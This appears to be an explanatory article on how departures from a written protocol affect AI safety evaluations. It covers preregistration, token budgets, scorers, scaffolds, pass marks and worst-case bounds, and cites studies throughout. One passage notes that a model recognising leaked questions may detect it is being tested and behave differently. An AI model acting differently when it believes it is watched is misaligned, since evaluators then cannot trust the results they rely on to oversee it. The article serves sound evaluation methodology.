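# Departures from the protocol in AI safety evaluations, and when they invalidate the results

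## What an evaluation protocol fixes and what counts as a departure

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and private evaluators also run tests. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Careful evaluators write a plan, called a protocol, before they start. The test they run often differs from the protocol, for example when a provider updates the model halfway through, or when a batch of runs crashes and someone has to decide what to do with it.

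Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new language model can carry out cyberattacks. The protocol lists 100 tasks, each of which asks the model to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden file. It names the exact version of the model and allows one million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Two scorers independently read the record of each task and decide whether the model solved it. The pass mark is 20 solved tasks, and the developer will release the model if it solves fewer and hold it back otherwise. The model solves 14, so the developer claims that it is below the danger threshold. If the test did not go as planned, the result may no longer support that claim.

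### The parts of a protocol

| Part | What the protocol of the example fixes | A possible departure |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version | The provider updates the model after task 60 |
| Prompts | The exact wording of every instruction | Someone adds a hint after the model misreads a task |
| Tools | A command line, no internet access | The network block fails and the model goes online |
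| Budget | One million tokens and one attempt per task | Evaluators halve the limit to save money |
| Items | 100 listed tasks | Ten tasks will not load, and evaluators swap in others |
| Scorers | Two people working independently | A model judge (a language model that scores answers) replaces one of them |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before the model acts | Evaluators also drop runs in which the model refused |
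| Analysis | A count of solved tasks, with a third person settling disagreements | Evaluators count a task only if both scorers agree |
| Pass mark | 20 solved tasks | The developer moves it to 25 |
| Decision | Release below 20, hold back otherwise | The developer releases at 21 with a warning |

Some definitions are narrower. *Best Practice*, the guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". This covers the items, the prompts and the scoring, but the guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. A safety evaluation also needs the pass mark and the decision in writing, because a developer can run all 100 tasks correctly and still change what the score means afterwards.

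The entries in a protocol have to be more exact than one might expect. In the template that Vaccaro (2026) proposes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, researchers record the precise model identifier, the prompts word for word, the limits on tokens and retries, the version of any model judge, and a rule for malformed or refused answers. For a model accessed through a provider, they also record the date of access, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated tests of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) under 2,430 combinations of settings such as model family, system prompt and outlier handling. The results ranged from strong anchoring, through none, to strong anchoring in reverse. Anchoring is not a reason to withhold a model, but a safety evaluation involves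 many of the same choices, and an evaluator who makes them after seeing the answers has considerable room to pick the result.

A protocol should leave some things open. Evaluators try out prompts and tools to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They may never have worked with the model before, so they cannot write the final prompt in advance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes plans that include rules for elicitation but leave out the final prompts and settings. The International Network treats one such rule as essential: evaluators should tune on different items from those that produce the reported score. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, with a handful set aside for first trials. If the protocol allows tuning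 on practice tasks, an engineer can rewrite the prompt twelve times on those tasks without departing from it, but rewriting the prompt on the 100 test tasks is a departure.

### Amendments, deviations and preregistration

A departure is any difference between the protocol and what the evaluators did. It is an amendment if they decided on the change, dated it and recorded it before anyone saw the data it affects. Every other departure is a deviation, whether accidental or deliberate. Suppose the developer in the example doubles the token limit. The change is an amendment if the team writes the new limit into the protocol on Monday and starts the runs on Tuesday. It is a deviation if the team doubles the limit after watching the model fail 60 tasks and then reruns those 60, even if someone records the change the same afternoon.

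Researchers do not always use "amendment" and "deviation" this way. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), an AI study that is not a safety evaluation, lists its amendments and deviations in an appendix. One was an amendment in the strict sense: before the confirmatory run, the team dropped a planned check on scoring reliability and substituted AI-assisted judgments and ten judgments by an author who could not see which system had produced each answer. After the original protocol had finished, the team recorded another "amendment" that gave failed answers a second attempt at correct citations. By then it presumably knew which answers had failed, so this was a deviation under the strict definition. The team reported the results with and without the second attempts, so readers can judge the difference.

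Preregistration means depositing the protocol before collecting data, with a date that outsiders can check. Researchers may still depart from the protocol, but readers can compare the finished study with it. The AI Security Institute uses the word differently, for documenting and approving its experiments, and even draft reports, before it starts work on a new model. The International Network's definition repeats that wording. Neither definition requires a deposit that outsiders can see. An internal plan can still help the team that wrote it stick to its methods, but outsiders can't verify when it was written.

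### Three questions to ask of a departure

Most departures can be classified by whether they were intentional, whether anyone had seen results when they happened, and which part of the protocol they affected.

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, provide unusually detailed examples for trying these out. They describe three repairs in their own research programme, in which a language model proposes rules for scheduling, payment and task assignment, and a program checks them. These were not safety evaluations either, but the software could fail in the same ways.

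Knowing whether a departure was intentional helps in judging motive, but much less in judging the damage to the results. In the task-assignment study, the scoring code altered the shared test data each time it ran, so testing each rule contaminated the test of the next, and all the rules got identical scores. The error was unintentional and didn't cause a crash, but the team caught it while debugging, before collecting data. If they had missed it, the study would have produced a complete set of plausible-looking numbers that were useless for distinguishing the rules.

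The timing of a change matters because people who have not seen the results cannot use them to decide what to change. The scheduling study crashed after the program had written 37 pairs of problems. The written protocol required the program to redraw any problem whose baseline had no workable solution, but the code did so only for training problems and failed on a held-out one. Strictly, the code was the departure, and the repair brought the run back to the protocol. But the program had written the 37 pairs before the repair, so Chen and colleagues also had to show that those pairs were sound, which they did by checking that each held-out baseline was workable.

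It can be hard to tell which part of a protocol a departure changed. Chen and colleagues report that none of their repairs changed a numbered criterion, a threshold or a scoring rule. However, one repair let simulated workers refuse a bad payment scheme, which changed the welfare figures that the main criterion compares. Chen and colleagues say this repair made the criterion work as written, but a stricter reader could call it a change to the measurement. Only Chen and colleagues, who made the repairs, have classified them.

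The 100-task example shows how these questions apply. In one case, a scorer falls ill after 40 tasks and the team brings in a model judge. The illness is an accident, but the team chooses the substitute when some results are already in, and the change affects the scoring of the other 60 tasks. In another case, a developer's model solves 22 tasks, and the developer then raises the pass mark to 25. That departure is deliberate, comes after the full result, and is enough on its own to reverse the decision.

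### Faulty protocols and exploratory testing

Evaluators can follow a protocol exactly and still get a worthless result. In the payment study of Chen and colleagues, a payment rule had to give workers no reason to lie about themselves, which in that design meant paying all 20 simulated workers the same amount. The worker with the highest costs needed at least 3.0 units to take part. Paying everyone that much would take 60 units, but the protocol set the budget at 50, so no payment rule could pass. Without the trial run that exposed this, the study would have recorded a success rate of zero, which a reader could have mistaken for evidence that language models cannot design payment schemes. Such a flaw is worse in a safety evaluation, where a low score is reassuring. If 85 of the 100 hacking tasks depended on a file that someone forgot to install, no model could reach the threshold of 20, and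 the developer would clear every model it tested while following the protocol throughout.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a milder case. The study registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, but the questions turned out to test factual recall. Gringras added a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison with no safety content. Without this departure from the protocol, the study would have presented a factual recall result as a sycophancy result.

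Exploratory testing has no fixed protocol to depart from. Experts at the AI Security Institute probe a model either by working through specified steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or by starting from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and seeing how far the model gets. An expert following a broad goal is meant to change tactics along the way. If the model does something dangerous, the evaluators learn that it can, but they learn much less if they find nothing, because nobody decided beforehand how hard to look.

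Exploration becomes a problem when someone presents it as a planned test, so Vaccaro's template asks researchers to say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A team that tested fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but it may also have registered the one that gave the answer it expected. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows one way to keep exploration separate from planned tests. Its team tried the method on 14 existing models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after that date. The team labelled its tests of five later models exploratory.

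### How common fixed protocols are

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. He gives no count, but the claim is probably close to true for public registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Some studies are preregistered, including Gringras's own study of 60,112 scored answers.

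The phrase is too strong, though, as a description of all planning fixed in advance. The AI Security Institute described its internal preregistration before February 2025, and the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, now calls preregistration best practice. Outsiders cannot learn from these documents how often institutes depart from their plans.

Guidance on how to do it has been thin. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, note that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends preregistration as a gold standard, but they find few practical details there or in other earlier work. Their own planning procedure has six phases:

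1. Set the goals of the evaluation and its criteria for success.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and deposit it in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilots, then collect the full data.
5. Explore the data and carry out the planned analysis.
6. Draw conclusions, and document and explain every deviation from the deposited plan.

Under the procedure, evaluators run pilots after depositing the protocol, and if they find a problem, they adjust the protocol and document the change. The fifth phase also lets them adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, which is more debatable. Under the definitions above, that is always a deviation, and it is safe only if the final report discloses it. The deposit may be public or private. Carro and colleagues illustrate the procedure by applying it to five finished studies and one hypothetical study, so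 there is no evidence yet of how it works in a live evaluation with a release date approaching.

Registration alone would not be enough to reveal departures from a protocol. In other sciences, according to *RegCheck* (2026), departures from registered plans are common and authors often fail to disclose them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, does list its own. Most AI results are reported in too little detail for readers to compare what was done with what was planned. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5 percent of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

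### Who judges a departure

The developer usually judges departures first, since it ran the test and holds the logs. It also has the most to gain from a lenient judgment, and its reports tend to give the least detail. Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' reports gave 16.6 percent of them.

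Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims by running their own tests, but they then have to judge their own departures from the protocol, often in a hurry before a release. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, as the first part of a registered plan for at least 30 papers with two coders.

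Auditors and regulators come later and depend on what the others wrote down. Carro and colleagues expect evaluations to become a standard part of audits and certification, and point out that an oversight body can also demand changes to a plan before the test begins. The International Network notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone else repeats the test). A departure can damage any of these, and a regulator who receives only the final score cannot detect the damage.

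## How a departure can change what a result supports

A departure weakens a result by breaking an assumption behind a claim, so it can invalidate one claim without affecting another. Suppose the internet block fails during the 100-task test and the model looks up published solutions. Its score of 14 is then poor evidence of what it can do unaided. But the developer claimed only that the model is below the danger threshold, and that claim still holds because the model would presumably not have solved more tasks without outside help.

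Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the idea into a formula, based on the theory of psychological and educational testing:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The inference someone wants to draw from an evaluation depends on assumptions as well as on the measurements taken on a set of models. If a model solved 14 tasks in an evaluation that departed from its protocol, it still solved them, but one of the assumptions may be false. When judging evidence, Freiesleben and Zezulka attach validity to the inference, though they consider this compatible with some philosophers' view that validity is a property of the test itself.

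Their procedure has four steps: state the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The last step lets evaluators make a narrower claim after a departure instead of keeping or discarding the whole result. If all 100 tasks ran with half the planned tokens, the developer can still claim that the model solved 14 tasks within 500,000 tokens each. That claim is weaker than the one the developer wanted to make, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general principle that stronger claims need more evidence.

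Evaluators can also set the limits of a claim before the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, includes a fixed ledger that lists the allowed answers and a forbidden inference for each question. For example, evaluators cannot infer that the science succeeded from a finding that the protocol ran correctly.

### Four kinds of damage

In the simplest case, a departure shifts the score, making it higher or lower than it would have been under the protocol, and a rerun would shift it the same way. The size of the shift depends heavily on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a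 set of very hard mathematics problems, although they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

The same change can also affect two systems differently on one test. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, had models fix software bugs with a limit of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. Models that started on the code at once fixed 59.6 percent of the bugs at both limits. Models that first had to write a plan, without seeing the bug report, fixed 36.2 percent at the lower limit and 51.2 percent at the higher one. In the logs, 46.2 percent of the planning runs ran out of tokens at the lower limit and 0.8 percent at the higher one, which probably explains the improvement. An evaluator who discovers that a token limit was wrong can therefore start by counting the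 runs that hit it.

A shift cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if it moves both scores by the same amount. Here the gap shrank from 23.3 points to 8.3. The result at the higher limit still suggests that planning hurt performance, but the evidence is much weaker, and a claim about how much it hurt does not carry over.

Unlike a shift, noise makes scores vary from run to run without pushing them in one direction. Evaluators add noise when they cut the number of tasks or attempts. For a model that solves 12 percent of tasks in the long run, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is 3.2 points with 100 tasks and 4.6 with 50. Repeating the test reduces noise but not a shift. The audit *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered identical requests, but the full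 ranking did not stay the same under resampling and reasonable changes of analysis.

Noise is a particular problem when a developer wants to show that an updated model is no more dangerous than the old one, because a sloppy comparison makes a real increase easier to miss. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues found that a planning workflow scored 10 points below direct work, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). They also tested for equivalence, with a margin of 10 points either way, but could not establish it, so the result was inconclusive.

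A departure can also change what the test measures. Replacing Gringras's mislabelled sycophancy questions did this openly and for the better. Other changes are easier to miss. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, describes a test that reports the success rate of attacks both with and without invalid outputs in the denominator. Suppose the model in the 100-task example solves 12 tasks and gives 30 malformed answers. Its success rate is 12 percent of all tasks, or 17 percent of those with a usable answer. Both figures are correct, but a pass mark set for one becomes a different standard when applied to the other.

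Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares asking someone for the capital of Laos with asking them to pick it from four cities. Both questions test geography, but someone who could not have named Vientiane can still answer the second. She makes the same point about biology, where a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a user whose own experiment has failed. Repeating the test won't reveal this problem. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss part of what it is supposed to cover.

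Finally, a departure can let someone choose the method after seeing the results, even though every option may be defensible on its own. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method that uses a model's internal activity to measure whether the model registers that it is being tested. The method needs a prompt that announces a test, but no rule determines its wording. Depending on the wording, the score rose or fell with model size in every model family in the study. Different prompts ranked the models differently, so averaging over many prompts would fix the comparison but adding test items would not.

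A departure can change what a result supports without anyone intending it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined published scores for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the reported score was above the median score from plausible prompts. A developer may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

### The arithmetic of choice

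Researchers often accept a 5 percent risk of a false finding, meaning that if there is no real effect, a test will still report one 5 percent of the time. Suppose a team runs k independent analyses where no effect exists. Each has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false finding, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore:

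1 − 0.95^k

If each analysis has an independent 5 percent chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 23 percent for five analyses and 40 percent for ten. In a safety evaluation, the false finding may be that a dangerous model is safe. A developer who runs ten such analyses on a model over the danger threshold and reports the most favourable result would then have a 40 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model.

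Analyses of the same answers usually overlap, so trying several raises the risk of a false positive less than it would if they were independent. If ten analyses always agreed, the risk would stay at 5 percent. For ten one-sided tests whose results follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it is about 25 percent. Fresh runs of a model are closer to independent than reanalyses of old answers, so rerunning a test until the score looks good raises the risk more.

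Running several analyses is easy to correct for if their number is known. A team that runs ten can set a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent for each, which keeps the risk of any false positive below 5 percent. But outsiders rarely know how many analyses a team ran. Vaccaro points out that published code lets others repeat the analysis the researchers settled on but doesn't show the ones they abandoned. A finding that holds in three models looks less robust if the team tested six and reported only the three where it held.

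The number can also be hard for the team itself to determine. Researchers who run only one analysis may have chosen it because of how the data looked, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The formula doesn't give a value for k in such a case, but 1 is too low.

### Which claims survive a shift

If evaluators know which way a departure pushed the score, they can often save one claim even when they have to give up another.

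| Departure | Likely effect on the score | "The model can do this" | "The model cannot do this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token limit was too low | Lowers it | Stands for the tasks it solved | Loses its support |
| Evaluators made little effort at elicitation | Lowers it | Stands for the tasks it solved | Loses its support |
| The answers had leaked to the model | Raises it | Loses its support | Stands |
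| The software told the model whether each answer was right | Raises it | Stands only for a model with such feedback | Stands |

A low token limit does not undermine a model's successes, but it can undermine a claim that the model cannot do something, because that claim assumes that a more serious attempt would also have failed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives reasons to doubt this assumption for many tests. If a model's success rate is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

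A low token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In separate cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points to the score. Within the range it tested, accidentally halving a large limit should therefore lower the score by about as many points as halving a small one.

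Sometimes a model fails a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI does not conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats elicitation as a way to verify that a model has not reached a dangerous level of ability. It acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance, and it leaves open how much effort is appropriate, though it suggests roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore means that it cannot do it with a given level of effort. A departure that reduces the effort weakens the claim, even if nothing visibly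 goes wrong.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. A high score may only show that the model remembered the answers, while a low score becomes more convincing because the model failed with the answers available. Freiesleben and Zezulka require test data to be independent of the model, which rules out training on the test questions. They tolerate some dependence, but evaluators may then need many more items for a reliable estimate.

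Feedback during the test is a milder form of help. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the models got feedback from the software on whether they were right, and 9.3 when they did not. If a test gives such feedback by mistake, the score still shows what a model can do when it has a reliable way to check its answers. Someone attacking a computer often has one, because they can see whether the break-in worked.

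The direction of the error isn't always obvious, however. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse in a later submission, so extra attempts can lower the score if only the last answer counts. A model that recognises leaked questions may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators who can't justify assuming one direction have to allow for error in both.

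### The worst-case bound

Knowing the direction also makes it possible to calculate the most a departure could have changed the score. Suppose this time that the model solves 12 tasks on the 100-task test, where the pass mark is 20. The developer then finds that six of the failed tasks ran with a limit of 500,000 tokens instead of one million. In the worst case, the model would have solved all six with the full limit and scored 18, so the result still supports the claim that it is below the threshold. If ten failed tasks had the wrong limit, the worst case would be 22, and the result would no longer support the claim.

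If a model solved s tasks, the threshold is T, and the departure affected m of the tasks the model failed, the claim that the model is below the threshold holds as long as s + m is less than T. Here the model solved 12 tasks and the threshold is 20. With seven affected failures, the corrected score could be at most 19, so the developer can still make its claim, but with eight it could reach 20. Affected tasks that the model solved do not matter for this claim, since correcting them could only lower the score. To test the claim that a model has reached the threshold, evaluators instead subtract the successes that the departure may have produced.

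Zhang and colleagues bounded the effect of a missing result. One of their 1,200 runs produced no valid result because the model kept requesting a tool it was not allowed to use. They analysed the data twice, counting the run once as a failure and once as a success, and required their conclusions to hold both ways. Showing the planner the bug report improved the success rate by 16.25 percentage points in one analysis and 16.67 in the other. The analysis made no assumption about why the result was missing, which was useful because the model's own behaviour had caused the gap. They chose this method before comparing the workflows' results.

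The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the model would solve every affected task if given more tokens, which will rarely be true. Evaluators can use logs to tighten it. Suppose ten failed tasks had the wrong limit, but in three of them the model submitted a wrong answer after using only 100,000 tokens. The limit probably made no difference to those three, unless the model had access to its token budget and used fewer tokens because of it. Without them, the worst case drops from 22 to 19. Evaluators can also replace the assumption with data by rerunning the affected tasks under the correct limit, which is a small bridging run. A rerun may be the only option if the wrong limit applied to the whole test, because all 88 failures would then be affected and the worst case would be 100, which makes the bound useless.

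A bound below the pass mark still leaves out sampling error. A score of 12 out of 100 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 20 percent for the model's success rate on tasks like these, and the worst case of 18 gives about 11 to 27 percent. So the developer can show that the model stayed below the pass mark on this test, but has much weaker grounds for saying it would stay below 20 percent on other tasks of the same kind. Small samples make this worse. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* reports a check that found no failures in 20 cases, and the true failure rate could still have been as high as 16.8 percent.

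The bound also covers only faults that someone noticed. Chen and colleagues rank faults by how easily they draw attention. A crash stops the run, an impossible setting produces strange results that a careful person might spot in a trial run, and an error in the scoring code may produce nothing unusual. They recommend checking most for the faults that are hardest to notice, although they base parts of this ranking on a single case each and call those parts working hypotheses. A developer who has found six tasks with the wrong limit should therefore ask how it found them and whether the same search would have found any others.

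The calculation also doesn't help if the count no longer measures hacking ability, or if the developer picked the pass mark after seeing the score. It deals only with shifts on a known set of tasks, so evaluators have to rule out other kinds of damage to the result separately.

### Does every departure void a result?

A strict rule that any departure voids the result prevents anyone from arguing afterwards that a convenient change was harmless, and it gives teams a strong reason to get the protocol right. Zhang and colleagues had such a rule for part of their study, which required valid results from all 1,200 runs. Because one run failed, neither half of that part counted as confirmatory evidence, even though all 480 runs at the higher token limit were complete. Zhang and colleagues kept the results as supporting evidence.

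That was an honest way to apply the rule, but the rule has little to do with how much a departure damages a result. The missing run could change one group's success rate by less than half a point, and the main finding from that group was a gain of about 16 points, so a rule that required discarding the data would have thrown away good evidence.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on the success rates of attacks on AI systems, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. This contradicts the strict view's further assumption that following the procedure makes a measurement valid. If two models need different prompts to show their full ability, identical prompts may make the comparison less fair. If the protocol contains a mistake, such as the unworkable budget that Chen and colleagues found, following it produces a bad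 result.

The strict view is strongest when someone chose the change after seeing the data. There is then no list of affected tasks to count, and the test may have had little chance of exposing a false claim, which philosophers of science call low severity. It's reasonable to demand a new test in that case, even if the change looks sensible.

### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosing a departure from the protocol is not enough to justify it. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers clearly disclose, but only if they also justify them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to AI and others none, makes disclosure the first of four levels of transparency. The next three are sharing the data and materials, having an independent party verify them, and testing whether the findings hold up on repetition.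 Studies that stop at disclosure call for cautious interpretation. Under the guidelines, strength in one kind of validity also does not make up for weakness in another, so disclosing a departure does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

*Frontier Lag* reports that its authors updated their coding scheme to match a registered rule but did not repeat the two-coder validation that their protocol required. This disclosure helps readers by showing that the check is missing, but it doesn't replace the check. The authors also keep a register of smaller deviations that they judged unimportant, which readers must request if they want to test that judgment.

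Disclosure helps most with choices made after the fact. If a team reports the result of every analysis it ran, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice and can correct for the number of attempts. They can do neither if the team writes only that "the analysis differed from the plan."

Disclosing a departure does not change the worst case. If the developer announces that ten failed tasks ran with the wrong token limit, the worst case is still 22, but readers can now work out what it would take to restore the claim. If the developer reruns three of the ten tasks with the full limit and the model fails them again, the worst case falls to 19.

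## Changes to the model, prompts, tools and test items

Small differences in how evaluators run a test can change the score, even with the same model and the same questions. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to token limits and to how their software read the answers. In the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras says this exercise is why he started measuring such effects on safety benchmarks. The resulting study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measures the effects of several kinds of departure from protocol and also contains a few departures itself.

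### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third benchmark tests for sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

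Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

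Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 runs. Models gave safe answers in 75.9 percent of direct runs, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met the equivalence margin he had registered, 2 percentage points either way. The 7.3-point fall under map-reduce amounts to about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

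These averages hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered Opus's overall score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, but Llama 4 and Gemini improved slightly. On the sycophancy questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Opus and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama 4, while the average across models rose by only 0.4 points. An evaluator who switched scaffolds halfway through a test and checked only that average would conclude that the switch had made no difference.

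Averaging over benchmarks causes the same problem. The multi-agent scaffold met the margin overall because a rise of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA partly offset a fall of 7.6 points on BBQ. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the margin individually. A finding of equivalence therefore holds for the mix of questions that produced it, and a developer who cares mainly about bias can't rely on this overall result.

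### Answer format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options from the sub-questions. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of the original questions contained recognisable option markers, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions did. The final call still included the whole question with its options.

He then restored the options to every sub-question call for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

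| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The repaired prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so restoring the options may not account for the whole recovery. Still, much of the apparent effect of a scaffold probably came from an accidental change to the questions.

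In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The open-ended format raised the share of safe answers from 33.7 to 53.3 percent on sycophancy, from 79.3 to 85.0 on TruthfulQA and from 94.3 to 99.2 on BBQ. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered the score from 85.4 to 76.2. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and Opus in open-ended answers.

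These shifts of roughly 5 to 20 points reflect a change in scoring as well as format, because software marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judge marked the open ones. A lenient judge could explain part of the gain. A language model audited 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient marks, but Gringras acknowledges that blinded human scoring would be a stronger check. In his control on factual recall, the format made a difference of only 1 point, but the control had just ten questions and a confidence interval from −16 to +15 points, so it can't rule out a lenient judge. The combined effect may still be the more useful figure for an evaluator deciding whether to change format partway through a test, since a new format usually requires a new way of scoring.

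### Prompt wording, tools and scaffolds

Changing only the wording of a prompt can have effects this large. In the second phase of his study, Gringras compared chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models given these instructions more often said that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six, by up to 18.7 points. So an evaluator who adds a line about bias to the prompt could inadvertently make a model look more biased.

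Changes to tools are easier to assess, because logs show whether the model used a tool. In the ReAct runs with such records, the model called a tool in 3,517 of 14,441, or about 24 percent. If the calculator had failed, most of these runs would have had no tool call for the fault to affect. The low rate of tool use also limits how widely the main ReAct result applies. Gringras gave the models no web search or other outside tools, and he warns that scaffolds that depend on them may behave differently.

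Even two scaffolds of the same kind can give very different results. Gringras ran DeepSeek on the same 50 BBQ questions with his own map-reduce scaffold and with the one in LangChain, a software framework for building agents. Accuracy fell by 28 points with his version and by 4 with LangChain's, in which the calls that answer sub-questions also include the original question. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but if a protocol named one version and the evaluators used the other, they would have to change the claim to use the score.

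### The keyword scorer

Changing a scorer can have similar effects, and the next section covers replaced scorers in general. The protocol of *Safety Under Scaffolding* specified a model judge for the refusal benchmark, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword scorer, which searched answers for typical refusal phrases. The two scorers agreed poorly over 11,622 answers, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

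Gringras compared a keyword scorer with a model judge on five exploratory findings. With the judge, a drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a rise of 3.6, and a 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement disappeared. The rate at which sub-calls seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3 to 4.4 percent. A fourth finding needed refining. Only the fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce stayed much the same, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. The keyword scorer tended to mistake long-winded reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds produce a lot of such reasoning, so the error affected some set-ups more than others and could reverse a comparison.

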